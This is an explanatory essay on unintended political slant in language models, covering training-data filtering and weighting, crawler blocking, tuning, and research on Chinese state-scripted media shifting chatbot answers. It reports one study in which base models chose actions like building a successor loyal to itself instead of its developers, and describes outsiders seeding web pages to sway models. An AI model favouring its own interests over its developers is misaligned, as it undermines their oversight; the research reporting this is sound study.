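# Unintended censorship and manipulation in language models' answers

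## What does it mean to say that nobody intended a slant?

A large language model is a program that has learned to write by processing a vast amount of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models to write their answers, which sometimes favour one side of a political question. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5, an older model from the American company OpenAI, the same questions about China in both English and Chinese. Human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, while on other subjects the language made no meaningful difference.

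OpenAI does not seem to have asked for a political slant. Its *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) says that the company's guidelines told the people who rated ChatGPT's answers not to favour any political group, and it calls any bias that emerges anyway a bug. There is also little reason to think that Beijing meant to influence American chatbots. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, by the same researchers, reports no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past.

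A slant is a consistent tendency to favour one side in what an answer includes, leaves out or emphasises. The Chinese-language slant looks like a by-product, an effect that nobody at the developer (the company that builds the model) aimed at, though someone there may have foreseen it. The opposite is a deliberate instruction, which is a rule, training target or filter that somebody put in place to suppress or promote particular content. But "nobody aimed at it" covers very different situations, partly because so many people contribute to a single answer.

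### How an answer comes about

In an invented case, dockworkers in a port town go on strike for three months. The union says the port company ran its cranes past their inspection dates, and the company says the strike drove the container trade to a rival port. Years later, somebody asks a chatbot what the strike was about.

A developer starts by collecting text, mostly from the public web, and discarding much of it. Few developers publish the details, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six models along with their data and code. The team used three automatic classifiers to score 7.75 billion web documents for quality, assigned each document to a tier by its highest score, and built training sets from the upper tiers. No step in this procedure involves politics, but if the port company put out tidy press releases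 while the union argued its case on a messy forum, filtering by quality could easily keep the press releases and drop the forum. The engineers who pick the classifiers and the cut-off make the decisions at this stage, as does, more loosely, everyone who did or didn't publish something about the strike.

The next step is data weighting, which sets how often the model sees text from each source in training. This need not match how much of that text exists. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists one mix of 50% general knowledge, 25% maths and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text, with more weight given to the best-rated sources late in training. A slant at this step would mean that the model sees one side's account of the strike more often than the other's. The people who set the mix usually have other goals. The K2 Team compared three candidate mixes by their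 predicted average score on thirteen standard tests of skills such as mathematics, coding, common sense and general knowledge, none of which measures political balance. The team picked the mix with the most web text, which had come last in small trial runs, because it was forecast to score highest in large models (57.4 points against 55.1 for the worst mix, at the largest size compared).

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, runs on this mix. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over and over. What comes out is a base model, which continues a text rather than helping a user. If nine sentences in ten about the strike blame the union, a continuation that blames the union becomes the likelier one, and nobody has decided anything about the strike. (That's the simple picture. Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023), in *Controlling Large Language Model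 Outputs*, warn that with so much text it is extremely hard to predict how a change in the data will alter what a model writes, and that developers themselves generally can't see everything in their datasets.)

Alignment tuning turns the base model into a helpful and safe assistant. It usually begins with example answers for the model to imitate. People can write these, but other models now write many of them. For this stage, the K2 Team used Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two models from Chinese companies, to produce both tasks and worked examples. Such answers can also carry the habits of the model that wrote them. When the team had an OpenAI model write programming exercises for pretraining, 73% of them ended with "Good luck!", and the team removed the phrase. A habit of calling strikes "damaging" in passing would be much harder to spot than a cheery sign-off. Developers also choose which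 examples to discard. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on models for phones and other small devices, describes a filter that removes examples containing refusals, and a rule like that affects every topic at once, including dock strikes.

The other main part of alignment tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs or sets of answers under the developer's guidelines, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and its scores guide the tuning. Some developers have another model do part of the comparing, using a list of written principles. In the eight-stage recipe of *Rufus-Air* (2026), RLHF comes last and shapes the open-ended quality that no automatic check can score. Political answers mostly depend on this kind of quality. A program can't check whether an account of a strike is fair, so the raters' tastes count for more. If they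 like smooth, cautious answers, the model may leave out the overdue inspections simply because mentioning them sounds like an accusation.

It's hard to name one person who decides at this stage, because somebody writes the guidelines, somebody else applies them, and the model extends the pattern to questions neither of them saw. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it gave reviewers a few categories to use, rather than detailed instructions for every input, and relied on the model to generalise from their ratings.

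In most chatbots, the developer or the deployer (a business that builds on the trained model) puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for model behaviour, notes that users may not be aware of these instructions. A shipping firm might tell its help-desk bot "do not discuss labour disputes", and the bot would then politely change the subject when a user asked about a strike. OpenAI has promised never to use system prompts in its own products to intentionally compromise objectivity. It encourages deployers to follow the same principle but doesn't require it.

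Separate programs called filters also screen the user's question or the finished answer, and whoever sets their thresholds decides what gets through. A filter for violent content could block an answer because it mentions a scuffle on the picket line. To the user, this looks much like a refusal by the model itself, although the wording may give a clue. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) treat error messages and identically worded denials as signs of a moderation rule, and refusals in varied wording as signs of tuning.

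Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, which lets in text that the developer never filtered or weighted. That text depends on what people publish and how the search engine ranks it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million articles from state media, reports that Russia's English-language state media cover international affairs broadly, while Ukraine's mostly cover Ukraine. There is presumably more Russian than Ukrainian state text, then, for an English search about a third country to find. OpenAI gives retrieved text no authority to instruct the model, but a page can shape an answer without giving instructions. If the port company's own history page ranks first, the chatbot may well repeat the company's account of the strike.

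### Omission, framing and false statements

A slant reaches the user in one or more of three forms. In omission or refusal, the answer leaves out the overdue inspections, or the chatbot won't discuss the strike. A refusal is any answer that declines the task, either openly or by doing something else. In framing, every fact is right, but the answer describes "the strike that cost the town its port". Factual distortion is a false statement, for instance that inspectors had cleared all the cranes.

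These don't rise and fall together, so measuring one can mislead about the others. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text. Framing in line with the Chinese state's position appeared in 15.98% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.85% of answers to English ones. Refusals were slightly less common in Chinese (3.38%) than in English (4.87%), so counting only refusals would have made the Chinese answers look freer.

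Omission is awkward to measure because it requires a standard for what the answer should have contained. Noels and colleagues used other models as the standard. They asked for descriptions of 2,371 political figures and counted an omission when a model left out a good or bad deed that most models mentioned, such as accusations of genocide against Stalin. This is a sensible way to catch a model that differs from the rest, but it can't catch a gap that all the models share. Shared gaps are likely if developers draw on the same web and filter it in similar ways. If every developer's quality filter had dropped the union's forum, every model would leave out the cranes, and this kind of audit (a test of models from outside, with controlled sets of questions) would miss the omission.

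The same study excluded the 8.8% of answers that did not match a reference article, treating them as hallucinations (made-up content), partly on the grounds that a provider is unlikely to make its model invent things on purpose. That is reasonable for a study of moderation, but it can miss unintended slant, since a false statement can favour one side whether or not anyone wanted it to.

### Four degrees of intent

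The same missing sentence about crane inspections could have any of four histories.

Somebody may have instructed the slant. Suppose the developer wants a contract with the port company and adds a line to its rating guidelines telling raters to mark down any answer that mentions the inspections. That instruction is deliberate in the ordinary sense, even if the line never becomes public.

The developer may also have foreseen the effect and accepted it. For example, an engineer might notice that the quality filter removes most union forums and say so in a meeting. The team agrees that this is a pity but ships the model anyway, because a fix would take two months and lower the test scores. Trade-offs like this are routine in model building, though most have little to do with politics. The K2 Team knowingly trained on maths solutions that nobody had checked, arguing that a wrong answer is a few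 bad tokens among thousands of useful ones. Developers have also been warned about filters. In 2023, Ji and colleagues cited research in which keyword filtering disproportionately removed text by and about minority groups.

A slant can also be unintended because no one noticed it, even though the filter and the loss are the same. The K2 Team's report includes a real example, again without any politics in it. In one large batch of coding examples, the project files were always in a folder called "/workspace". The team had worked hard to vary the tasks but had overlooked the folder. The trained model kept looking for "/workspace" on machines where the files were somewhere else, and its pass rate fell by 40%. The team found the problem because a test score dropped. A lopsided account of a dock strike doesn't lower any score that developers usually track, so it could go unnoticed for years.

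In the last history, an outsider intended the effect and the developer did not. The port company pays a marketing firm to publish two thousand web pages praising its safety record, hoping chatbots will absorb them, and the developer collects the pages along with everything else. This history covers only outsiders who meant to influence the model, so it excludes a government that censors newspapers to control its own citizens and happens to tilt a foreign chatbot as well. Princeton SPIA (2026) quotes Brandon Stewart, one of Waight's co-authors, as saying that states' efforts to shape discourse can influence models they don't control "sometimes unintentionally". On the present evidence, the Chinese-language slant is an unintended side effect for both the developer and the government.

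A slant can move from one of these histories to another while the answers stay the same, because the histories describe what people knew and wanted at a particular time. If somebody reports an unnoticed slant to the developer, and the developer understands the report but changes nothing, the slant becomes an accepted one. An accidental slant can even become intended policy if the developer changes its rules to match. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the company's published rules. It says that OpenAI treats this as a serious bug, which can be fixed by adjusting either the behaviour or the rules.

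### "Censorship" and "manipulation"

The words "censorship" and "manipulation" are common in writing about slanted models, and both sound like accusations. As a working definition, censorship means suppressing information or opinion on a politically sensitive matter, whether by refusal, omission or evasion. Manipulation means influencing what people believe or do in a way that bypasses their own weighing of reasons and evidence.

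Whether "censorship" or "manipulation" requires intent is disputed, and studies also differ on what counts as censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, counts omitted terms and vague answers as well as refusals. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) covers only explicit refusals over political content and excludes selective framing. Noels and colleagues first define censorship as deliberate, then drop that requirement in a footnote because someone studying a model from outside often can't assess intent.

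## How do the choice and weighting of training text tilt answers?

Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to the words that come next. Suppose a share q of the sentences about the dock strike use framing A ("the strike that cost the town its port") and the rest use framing B ("the strike over the unsafe cranes"). If the preceding text doesn't show which framing will follow, the model gives A some probability r and B the remaining 1 − r. Its penalty for each sentence is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the framing that appeared. Over many sentences this averages −q log r − (1 − q) log(1 − r), which is smallest when r equals q. If q is 40%, the average penalty is 0.673 when r is 40%, 0.693 when r is 50% and 0.984 when r is 10%. Training pushes the model towards the lowest average penalty, so it ends up with roughly the proportions of its corpus.

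When the text comes from several groups of documents, q is a weighted mean. Call the number of documents that the model sees from each group w (counting repeats) and the share of them that use framing A p. The learned rate is then about

(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

In an invented example, a shipping magazine has 1,000 documents on the strike, 80% of which use framing A, and a group of local forums has 4,000, 30% of which use it. Framing A then appears in 800 + 1,200 = 2,000 of the 5,000 documents, or 40%. Because the magazine's prose is good, an engineer trains the model on it four times as often. The magazine now counts as 4,000 documents, 3,200 of them with framing A, and A's share rises to 4,400 out of 8,000, or 55%.

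A fifteen-point shift can have a large effect, depending on how the chatbot turns probabilities into words. If it samples in proportion to them, it will use A in 55% of its answers. If it always picks the likelier framing, it will switch from B to A in every answer, even though nobody ever considered the strike.

The example assumes that all documents are equally long and that four showings of a document teach the model four times as much as one, which they may not. It also ignores what the model learns from text on other subjects, such as other strikes. Its biggest simplification is probably that it has the model learn a single rate for every question. A model learns what tends to follow the words in front of it, so a question phrased like the magazine will draw an answer closer to the magazine's 80%. The Chinese-language slant in GPT-3.5 fits this, since a question in Chinese draws an answer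 closer to what Chinese text usually says. Alignment tuning comes afterwards and can change the answers again.

Still, a direct test supports the basic claim. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems with contradictory solutions, where the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the models split their probability about evenly. When 60% of the solutions were wrong, the models preferred the wrong one in 72% of pairs, and at 80% wrong they preferred it in 90%. A model that reproduced the training proportions exactly would prefer the majority answer in every pair, so these models reproduced them imperfectly, but they clearly followed the majority. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its results on arithmetic and algebra may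 not carry over to politics.

### What the corpora contain

If the weighted mean also roughly describes political answers, a model's stances should resemble those in its training text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues studied OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open models whose developers publish their training text. They chose these models partly because their corpora barely overlap, so a shared source couldn't explain a shared slant.

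They drew between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each corpus, leaving out the code and mathematics parts. Two language models then classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with "neutral" including everything that had no political content.

| Corpus | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
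| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data | OLMo 3, tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents were about 1.7 to 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones, with the highest ratios in the tuning data. Political documents made up about 2.5% of the tuning data, compared with 5.4% of the pretraining data.

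To compare the data with the models, Ceron and colleagues looked at eight policy issues, including migration, welfare, environmental protection, and law and order. For each issue, they counted the documents for and against a policy, again using a language model to classify them. They also asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They put each statement in 72 ways and collected 30 answers to each version. This was a sensible precaution. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) notes that small changes in question format can substantially shift the position a test measures.

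Across seven pairings of a model with a corpus, the stances in the data and in the models correlated at 0.88 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. Six of the correlations ranged from 0.88 to 0.96. Pythia's was 0.66 and not statistically significant, because the model gave so many unusable answers. OLMo 3 already had a correlation above 0.9 as a base model, so its tuning data can't be the only source of the match.

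More than 93% of the documents in every corpus were neutral, so the ratios describe a small share of the text. This limits the evidence less than it seems to, because the weighted mean for a topic depends on the documents about that topic. Unrelated pages, such as recipes, don't dilute an opinion on migration.

Using language models as judges is a bigger worry. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-4's classifications of news sources skewed slightly left compared with people's. Ceron and colleagues checked their judges against human labels on news articles. The judges correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and they labeled most of the left-leaning articles they missed as neutral. If they made the same mistake in the corpora, the real imbalance is larger than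 the table shows.

As another check, Ceron and colleagues counted how many politically slanted documents came from left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets. Of the documents they could match to an outlet, between 80% and 86% came from left-leaning ones. This is weaker support than it looks, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79%) lean left by their definition, so the corpora are only slightly more left-leaning than the list.

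The correlation is imprecise because each pairing has only eight data points. For Falcon 2, the plausible range is 0.46 to 0.98. The correlation also compares the pattern of stances across issues, not their strength, so it would be just as high if a model were half as opinionated as its corpus. And the four pretraining corpora are so similar (0.96 on average) that The Pile would presumably predict Falcon 2's answers about as well as Falcon's own corpus does. The result is therefore consistent with models absorbing the stances in their training text, but also with a common cause behind both. Ceron and colleagues themselves describe the link as associative.

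### Changing the text and watching the answers

An experiment that changes only the training text can show whether that text causes a slant, which a correlation alone can't. In influential early work from 2023, Feng and colleagues traced political slants from pretraining text through language models to later tasks such as classifying text. The models they used are now several generations old.

A recent successor, *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), used two sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers further trained one copy of each size on political articles from Wikipedia and another on articles from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the Grok model of Elon Musk's company xAI. The articles came from a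 set of 52,304 that exist in both encyclopedias, so the copies were trained on different treatments of the same subjects.

Each copy then debated 62 political propositions with simulated users over five turns, and the researchers recorded how often it ended up accepting or extending the user's argument. They also had left-wing and right-wing users defend the same positions for different reasons. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it as state overreach.

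After statistical adjustment, the smaller Wikipedia-trained model accepted left-wing users' arguments 13.1 percentage points more often than right-wing users'. In the Grokipedia-trained copy, the gap was −1.2 points, a slight tilt the other way. For the larger model, the gap was 8.6 points with Wikipedia training and 0.1 with Grokipedia training. Since the two copies of each model had the same design and faced the same debates, the difference must come from the training text.

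The text changed the model's receptiveness to other people's arguments, though, which isn't quite the same as changing its own opinion. Training heavily on one encyclopedia at the end is also unlike slightly changing its share in a mix of trillions of words. The two encyclopedias may differ in style and accuracy as well as in politics, so this experiment doesn't show which difference caused the effect.

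*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the weighting example by training models from scratch on different mixes of text, though it studied the behaviour of AI systems rather than politics. Each model chose between a good and a bad action for an AI assistant, such as building a successor loyal to its developers or one loyal to itself. The base model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1% of the training text, lowered the rate to 9%. Adding the same amount of text about badly behaved AIs instead raised it only from 45% to 51%.

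An average over the whole corpus seems unable to explain a 36-point change from 1% of the text. An average over only the documents on the topic explains it better, since the team had written thousands of documents for nearly every situation in the test. But the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions with no matching documents, so the models had learned something more general than answers to particular questions. A simple average also doesn't explain why the effects in the two directions were unequal. The formula is therefore useful for predicting which way an answer will move, but it predicts the size of the change poorly.

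When text is added during training may matter too. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last 10% of base-model training. Developers often favour their best-rated sources at that stage, so a preference for well-written text could have an outsized effect then.

### What filters take out

Filtering is the extreme case of weighting, because it sets a document's weight to zero. This is how the overdue crane inspections could go missing from an answer. Tice and colleagues also tested filtering. Removing most discussion of AI, which took out about 9% of the pretraining text, lowered the rate of bad choices from 45% to 31%.

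The crudest filters are word blocklists, which discard any passage that contains a listed word. They are meant to remove pornography and abuse, but they also remove text by people who discuss sexuality or quote an insult to object to it. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reports that Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a widely used web corpus built with such a list, in 2021 and found that filtering had removed text about minority groups. Ji and colleagues also mention this kind of loss.

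In a newer test, Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to samples of a 2024 web crawl, each containing about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people. The results varied by filter, though they conclude that filters affect women most. The blocklist behind C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Quality classifiers removed far more text than blocklists did, and they removed a larger share of the mentions of men. A classifier based on Wikipedia cut 15.1% of the mentions of Western men and 12.7% of those of Western women, and one based on a collection called WebText cut 44.6% and 33.1%. A developer who swaps one filter for another can therefore change whether men or women lose a larger share of their mentions, probably without knowing it.

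To build a quality classifier, a developer picks text that it considers good and trains a small program to tell this text from the web at large. The developer then throws away pages that don't resemble the chosen text. *Data Caricatures* (2025) lists several such filters that used Wikipedia, books or OpenWebText as their examples of good text. OpenWebText is an open collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times, so their votes helped decide what counted as quality. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 finding by Gururangan and colleagues that filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas.

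These classifiers can also reward features that nobody meant them to measure. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found one that gave higher scores to shorter texts. That preference could have a political effect, because a union's account of a safety dispute might well run longer than a company's denial.

Some newer filters have a language model rate the text against a written definition of quality. People could debate that definition if developers published it, but many don't. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to describe filtering vaguely or not at all.

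The Pile and RefinedWeb, which Ceron and colleagues describe as the least curated of their pretraining corpora, have the highest ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning text. The more heavily curated OLMo 3 corpora have lower ratios. This is evidence against the plausible idea that quality filters create the corpora's leftward tilt by favoring educated, urban prose. However, the corpora differ in too many ways for it to show that curation reduces the tilt.

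### Publishers that block crawlers

Some text never reaches the filters because publishers keep out AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages). They do this mostly through robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the crawlers it doesn't want. Compliance is voluntary, but tests in 2025 found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the non-profit web archive Common Crawl obeyed the file. Publishers generally want control over their work or payment for it, and give little thought to how blocking crawlers might slant a chatbot's answers.

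Some kinds of news outlets block AI crawlers more often than others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked 3,668 news outlets and found that 58.0% of politically neutral ones barred OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. So did 55.4% of outlets that a media-rating site scored high for factual reporting, but only 3.7% of those it scored low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

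As a rough calculation, suppose that neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets published the same amount, and that a developer collected everything it was allowed to. Neutral text would fall from 33% of the news in the corpus to 19%, while left-leaning text would rise to 37% and right-leaning text to 44%. Blocking would then favour right-leaning text over left-leaning text, the opposite of the tilt that Ceron and colleagues measured, and both over neutral text.

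The actual change so far seems to be much smaller. In FineWeb, a large open corpus drawn from Common Crawl, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of text from strongly partisan websites grew from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. They also report much steeper growth between the periods before and after 2023, but don't reconcile the figures. They don't claim that blocking caused the rise. Developers can still use pages collected before the blocking began, and some buy access. The *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, for example, allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others, so blocking may tilt one company's model and not another's. Gaps would probably appear first in coverage of recent events, which older pages don't include.

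A developer might not notice this. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also scored samples of FineWeb with the classifier that the dataset's makers use to pick out educational text, and the share that passed rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then. A developer that watched only this score would think its data was improving.

### Is a skewed corpus a fault?

The web is uneven before developers select anything from it. Some people write far more than others, and journalists, academics and activists write for a living. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, mentions of Western men outnumbered mentions of Western women by 3.8 to one before any filtering, and the harshest quality classifier reduced the ratio to about 3.2 to one. If most of the widely read news outlets in the United States lean left, a corpus that collects them faithfully will too. A developer who wanted equal amounts of left-leaning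 and right-leaning text would have to discard some text from the larger side or repeat text from the smaller one, which is also a political choice.

This is a good answer to the charge that selection caused the skew, and in some cases it can be checked. In the magazine example, the first 40% came from who wrote about the strike, and the extra 15 points came from the engineer. Comparing a corpus before and after each step would also separate these two sources of skew in real cases, though usually only the developer can do it. The reply matters less to the user, who gets a slanted answer either way.

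Another version of the reply is that a corpus may lean because the facts do. A page that accurately explains why the climate is warming could easily count as support for environmental protection, and nobody should want a model trained on equal numbers of pages for and against the greenhouse effect. Ceron and colleagues decline to call the stances they measured "bias" and don't argue that developers should balance the two sides. But this defence only covers questions of fact. A majority of documents can't settle whether a country should admit more migrants or cut its budget, because those questions also depend on values.

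Training does not find the truth by itself either. When each wrong solution in Krestnikov's experiments was a random slip, his 86-million-parameter models gave the right solution 59% of the probability, compared with the 50% that plain copying would give. Random errors are harder to learn because they don't form a pattern. When the wrong solutions consistently followed a single false rule, the advantage disappeared in nearly all his tests, including those on models of up to three billion parameters. If the same holds for news and history, a model has some protection against unrelated errors from many people, but very little against one organised source that repeats the same story, as state-coordinated media (news that a government has scripted or selected) often do.

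## Can a government shape a model it does not control?

The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department writes scripts that newspapers print as ordinary news, so the same sentences appear in many papers at once. The department has no authority over OpenAI or Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, and China's national firewall blocks ChatGPT. The scripts could still reach those companies' models through the open web.

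Waight and colleagues tested whether they do, and whether they change the answers. Outsiders can't inspect the companies' training data, so no single test could settle the question. The team ran six tests, using public data and models for some and questioning commercial chatbots for the rest.

### State text in the training data

The team started with 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping, through approved news. They looked for this state-coordinated media in CulturaX, a public training corpus drawn from Common Crawl that contains 189 million Chinese documents. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state article. Two research assistants checked a sample by hand, and even among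 the weakest matches they judged 86% and 95% of the pairs to be copies of each other or of a common source.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, and matches were more common in documents about politics. The rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% among documents that mention particular leaders or political institutions, while it stayed close to the average among documents about football or the weather. For answers about politics, the higher rates matter more than the average.

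Waight and colleagues also say that the matches are about 41 times as numerous as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The two counts aren't quite comparable, because the matches were identified by copied text and the Wikipedia documents by web address. When they searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as the state's, the ratio was about 12.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. Others were on the sites of a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a publisher of online fiction, so a developer who left out official websites would still train on most of this text. Most of the documents were pages with some overlapping passages rather than full reprints, partly because official phrasing spreads across the Chinese internet without anyone ordering it.

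CulturaX is public, though, and commercial developers may use different data. Models can sometimes reproduce text that appeared repeatedly in their training data, so the team used this to investigate what undisclosed datasets contain. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each. The models produced a near copy of the ending for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. The rate was no higher for 1,000 phrases typical of the rest of the Chinese web.

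The models had very likely trained on some of this text. A model might be able to finish a formulaic slogan without having seen it, but the team estimated that the state's phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones. The models also recited a few randomly chosen three-sentence passages from widely reprinted scripts. We can't tell from the recitation rates how much of the text the models had trained on, because the team deliberately chose the phrases that a model would be most likely to memorise.

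### What scripted news does to a model

A model could train on state media without changing its views, so the next step was an experiment. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and gave copies of it additional pretraining on one of three sets of documents:

- news articles that followed a government script;
- unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length;
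- random Chinese web pages from CulturaX, without the state-coordinated ones.

The team then gave all the copies the same English-language tuning so that they could answer questions. They asked each copy 144 questions about China, in Chinese, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to China's government than the one from a Llama without the extra Chinese text. A result of 50% would mean no change. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time.

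That number would be hard to interpret on its own, because people in China may write more warmly about their country than foreigners do, even without a script. A model with weak Chinese might also answer differently after training on any Chinese text. Training on the random web pages gives a measure of these effects. It also made the answers more favourable, but less so than training on the scripts did.

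Unscripted articles on similar subjects from the same years also had a weaker effect than the scripted ones. The scripts therefore add something that neither the language nor the subject can explain, even if news about party congresses and economic plans flatters the government whoever writes it.

If anything, these comparisons understate the state's total influence, because the unscripted articles came from state-controlled media and many of the random web pages had passed through Chinese censorship. The experiment measures what scripting adds to an already controlled press. A comparison with a free Chinese press would probably show a larger gap.

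When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model and the one trained on random web pages both answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system. The one trained on scripted news also answered no and described China as a democratic country whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy".

There are good reasons not to apply the 80% figure to ChatGPT. Llama was trained on the scripts all together at the end of its training, while in commercial training they are scattered among far more text and followed by much more tuning. The figure also measures how often an answer was more favourable, however small the difference. Waight and colleagues say the experiment shows a plausible mechanism, but that they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

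In the experiment, the scripts changed answers most in Chinese. Among other languages, the effect was largest in those that share written characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese. English answers also changed, but less. If commercial models have absorbed the same kind of text, they should be friendlier to China's government in Chinese than in English, and outsiders can test that prediction.

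### The same question in two languages

GPT-3.5 fit this prediction, with raters preferring its Chinese-prompted answers to questions about China 75.3% of the time. The team had registered its plan in advance, and it translated each pair of answers into a single language so that the nine raters couldn't tell which answer came from a Chinese question. On questions that weren't about China, they picked the Chinese-prompted answer 52.8% of the time, no different from guessing. The result therefore can't come from GPT-3.5 being more positive about everything in Chinese, or from translation making an answer sound kinder.

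The team repeated the test on more models, using a language model as the judge. The Chinese-prompted answer was more favourable to China in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The share was higher for the better model in each pair, possibly because larger models memorise more of their training text.

Asking in Chinese also made several models friendlier to Russia and North Korea, though not to the United States or Britain. Training text that follows Beijing's foreign policy would explain this better than national pride, which could explain warmth toward China but is a poor explanation for warmth toward North Korea.

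Still, a gap between two languages doesn't show which answer is slanted. People writing in English have their own attitudes to China, and companies may tune their models more thoroughly in English, so part of the gap could come from the English side. The audit also can't separate the influence of state media from that of Chinese writers' sincere views, so it depends on the Llama experiment for support. The team also compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that must comply with China's rules for AI. DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China on 99% of the prompts, whichever language the team used, which suggests that an unintended effect of training data may be noticeable but still much weaker than direct control.

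The researchers' own questions were rather blunt ("Is Xi Jinping a dictator?"), so they also tested questions from real people. They took 822 prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a dataset of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share, and 130 more from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. Every model again answered more favourably in Chinese.

The team estimates that about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in the WildChat data opened with a request related to Chinese politics. Half of these requests were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a document for work, and only 30% were for information or an opinion. A slant in such writing could reach readers who never used the chatbot.

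### Other countries and newer models

If state control of the media causes the Chinese gap, other countries with controlled media should show similar gaps. To test this, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, including Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Poland and Iceland. This rule excludes languages such as Spanish, because the Spanish text that models are trained on comes from many countries with different media laws. They asked four GPT and Claude models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the local language, and compared the answers with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

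Where the press was less free, answers in the local language were more favourable to the country's government than answers in English. In the freest countries there was little difference, or local-language answers were slightly more critical. To check whether some languages produce more favourable answers about any country, the team also asked about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern appeared only in answers about the home country. It also mostly held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language.

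But this is a correlation across 37 countries, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways. Some are poorer or publish less online, and their citizens may hold different views of authority for reasons other than censorship. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence best fits all six. That seems right for China, where they have evidence at each step from the newspaper script to the chatbot's answer, but for Turkmenistan or Vietnam they have evidence only of the chatbot's answer.

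Waight and colleagues ran their audits between late 2023 and early 2025, so the models they tested are now old. Their companion website has a replication on current models. In the paper, they report that the results for recitation, for Chinese and English, and for press freedom held in the newest models at the time of publication.

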